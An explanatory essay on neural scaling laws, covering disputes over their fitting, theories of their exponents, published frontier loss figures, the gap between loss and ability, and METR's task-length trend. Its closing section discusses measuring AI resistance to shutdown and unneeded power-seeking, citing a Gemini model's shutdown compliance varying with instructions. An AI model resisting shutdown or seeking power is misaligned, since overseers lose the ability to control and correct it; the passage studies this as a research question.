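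Developers had acted on the 2020 law, and according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), they therefore trained early language models on too little data. Hoffmann's team tested its own law by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on about four times as much data with roughly the same computation. The test was risky because the 2020 law favoured the larger model, but Chinchilla did better.

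Researchers later traced most of the disagreement to differences in which parameters the two teams counted, how slowly they raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at the start of training, and how carefully they chose such settings for each model size. These choices mattered most for small models, which researchers use to fit the laws.

To measure how much the settings matter, Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law appeared. With 64, a law appeared but predicted the larger model poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. About 8% of combinations came close to the best loss in the smallest models, compared with 28% in a model of 134 million parameters. Trying too few combinations therefore makes the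 small models look worse than they need to be, which bends the curve. The researchers warn that extending the law compounds small errors even with good settings.

The law describes the best loss that a model of a given size can reach, so a researcher has to make the background assumption that the trained models reached it. Lourie and colleagues propose checking that assumption separately. They try hyperparameters at random and fit the lowest losses with the noisy quadratic, a distribution that losses should follow near the best hyperparameters.

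### Many curves through the same points

The formula is also uncertain, because quite different versions can fit the same runs. Suppose researchers measure losses of 3.00, 2.69 and 2.45 with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation. The law L = 1.5 + 1.5·C^(−0.1), in which the loss never falls below 1.5, fits all three. The law L = 3·C^(−0.0443), which has no such floor, fits them to within 0.7%. Reaching a loss of 1.88 would take about a million units of computation under the first law but only about 40,000 under the second.

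Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted scaling laws to four sets of real training runs with the standard method, then looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well. When they extrapolated these alternatives to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. This was partly because the standard method often stopped short of the best fit. But in an artificial example, two laws within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

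This does not contradict the success with jets, because the two tests involve predicting different quantities. The curves are so flat that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in computation. With an exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in the excess loss corresponds to an error of about 22% in the computation. Scaling laws therefore predict the loss from a given computing budget much more accurately than the budget needed to reach a given loss.

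Scaling does not always follow a single power law. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) reports that the error of networks trained on materials data falls with one exponent up to a certain amount of data and with another beyond it. A fit to only the data before that point would not have predicted the change. The Titius–Bode rule for the distances of the planets failed in the same way, because it was a formula with no mechanism to show where the pattern ends.

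### What might explain the exponents

A theory that derived the exponents from something else would help to show where the laws should hold. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, propose one for the case in which data, and not size or computation, is the limit. It has three steps:

1. In a text of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P, so a model can learn only real correlations that are stronger than this.
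2. The correlation between tokens *n* places apart weakens as n^(−κ). The greatest distance from which a model can learn therefore grows as P^(1/(2κ)).
3. The more earlier tokens a model can use, the less uncertain the next one is. The uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−γ).

Together these imply that the excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2κ)). Both γ and κ are properties of the text, and anyone can estimate them before measuring how loss falls with data. For a collection of short children's stories, the researchers found γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88, which gives

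0.325 / (2 × 0.88) = 0.185

They predicted an exponent of 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. They then trained networks from scratch on different amounts of each kind of text. The measured exponents agreed with the predicted ones, within the uncertainties, over most of the range for the stories and all of it for the articles.

Unlike a fitted curve, this prediction had no constant left to adjust to the loss curve, and it could have failed. The agreement is looser than it sounds, since the Wikipedia figure is uncertain by 0.025 either way, about a sixth of its value. The researchers found κ by counting tokens, but they estimated γ from the losses of their largest trained networks, so the inputs are not fully independent of the result. Several kinds of model gave consistent values of γ, including a non-neural one based on counting, which makes a shared error less likely.

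The tests were also small. The networks could learn only from the previous few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences. The largest current models train on trillions of tokens and can use more than 100,000 at once, and Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether their theory applies at that scale.

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, offer a different explanation. They assume that text consists of patterns, a few very common and many rare, and that a network learns the common ones first. If the frequency of the *k*th most common pattern is proportional to k^(−a), the excess loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent (a − 1)/a. Their theory also yields the 2020 and 2022 laws as two cases in which different resources run short. So far they have tested it only on artificial data for which they chose *a* themselves. To test it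 on real text, somebody would have to define "pattern" precisely enough to count patterns.

A power law alone does not favour either theory, so a theory has to get the exponents right. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found power laws when they trained networks on random walks, which have none of the structure of language.

### The frontier in late 2026

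Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, but two did so late in 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released OpenAI's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. The figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models.

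Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence against the common view that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

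Raschka seems right about that, but the two companies' curves can't be used to test a scaling law, because they plot loss against the date, and a scaling law relates loss to computation, model size or data. To test the law on frontier models, an outsider would need to know how much computation each model used and what loss the company had forecast, and the curves show neither.

The constants also change as developers improve their methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models' test scores as much as using 12 times the computation would have, and better network designs and training methods improved them as much as using 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computation needed in 2019 for the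 same result. A scaling law fitted in 2019 describes models trained with that year's methods and has no term for later improvements.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. By Meehl's standard this is a weak prediction, because it does not name the capabilities. The date is also uncertain, because loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months on the recent slope but in nearly three years on the slope of 2022 to 2025.

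### Loss and ability

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's data. He is the same Jared Kaplan who led the 2020 study. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, with a score that combines many tests of ability:

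| Model | Loss after pretraining | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, so a forecast based on loss alone would have ranked it first, but it scores below two of the others.

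Models whose parameters anyone can download also become more capable at a given loss. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that this improvement is 52% as fast as the overall improvement of the best such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. Somebody who tracked only loss would therefore miss about half of their progress.

Scores on individual tests are harder to forecast than a combined score. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, some scores rise steadily, some level off and some get worse. They compared two ways of predicting the scores on 66 tests. The usual formula, an S-shaped curve fitted to each test, was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, even though the researchers gave it the model's true loss at each later point in training. A neural network trained on the records of earlier models was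 off by 2.0. On kinds of model not in those records, the formula's errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones. The neural network forecast better but isn't based on a stated law, which makes it harder to say why its forecasts should be trusted outside the familiar cases.

### How long a task AI can finish

The length of the tasks that AI can complete has also grown at a fairly regular rate. METR timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimated, for each AI model, the length of task that the model had a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was roughly 50 minutes for the best models of the time.

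That trend implies about seven hours by December 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has been at least as fast as the trend. This is a success for a simple extrapolation, and the length of tasks a model can finish is closer to what people want to know than its loss is.

This trend, however, is less well explained than a scaling law. Its horizontal axis is the date, and time alone does not improve a model. Spending, computing power, data and training methods all grew over the same years, and the trend does not separate their effects. If spending stopped growing, a scaling law would at least predict how the smaller budget should change the loss, while extrapolating a trend in dates would give the same result as before. OpenAI's loss figures followed one line for more than three years and then another that was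 seven times as steep.

### A law for goals?

None of these laws has a term for what a system is trying to achieve. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, test scores measure whether it gets answers right, and METR measures the length of the tasks it can finish. A model that accepts shutdown could score the same on all three as one that resists it. Even a perfect scaling law for loss would therefore not answer the question raised by instrumental convergence.

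In principle, researchers could look for a law of that kind. They could train a series of models of increasing size by the same method, measure how much each gives up to delay being shut down, fit a curve to the results from the smaller models, and predict the figure for a larger one before training it. Three obstacles would make this harder than forecasting loss.

Rare behaviour takes many trials to measure, whereas every token in a long text adds to the measurement of loss. If an agent sought unneeded power in 1% of tasks, researchers would need about 10,000 tasks to see it 100 times, enough to estimate the rate to within about a tenth of its value. The SysAdmin experiment gave each model 400 tasks.

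The rates also depend on factors that scaling laws leave out. Changing the instructions raised one Gemini model's immediate compliance with a shutdown from 7% to 100%. Reinforcement learning, which made a large difference between GPT-4o and o3, could change an agent's behaviour as much as its ability without changing the pretraining loss.

Finally, small models may provide no data for extrapolating resistance to shutdown. A network of 4 million parameters predicts text badly, but its loss is still a point on the scaling curve. The same network cannot plan an office task or work out that a shutdown would interrupt it, so finding zero cases of resistance in it would not show whether a larger model would resist.
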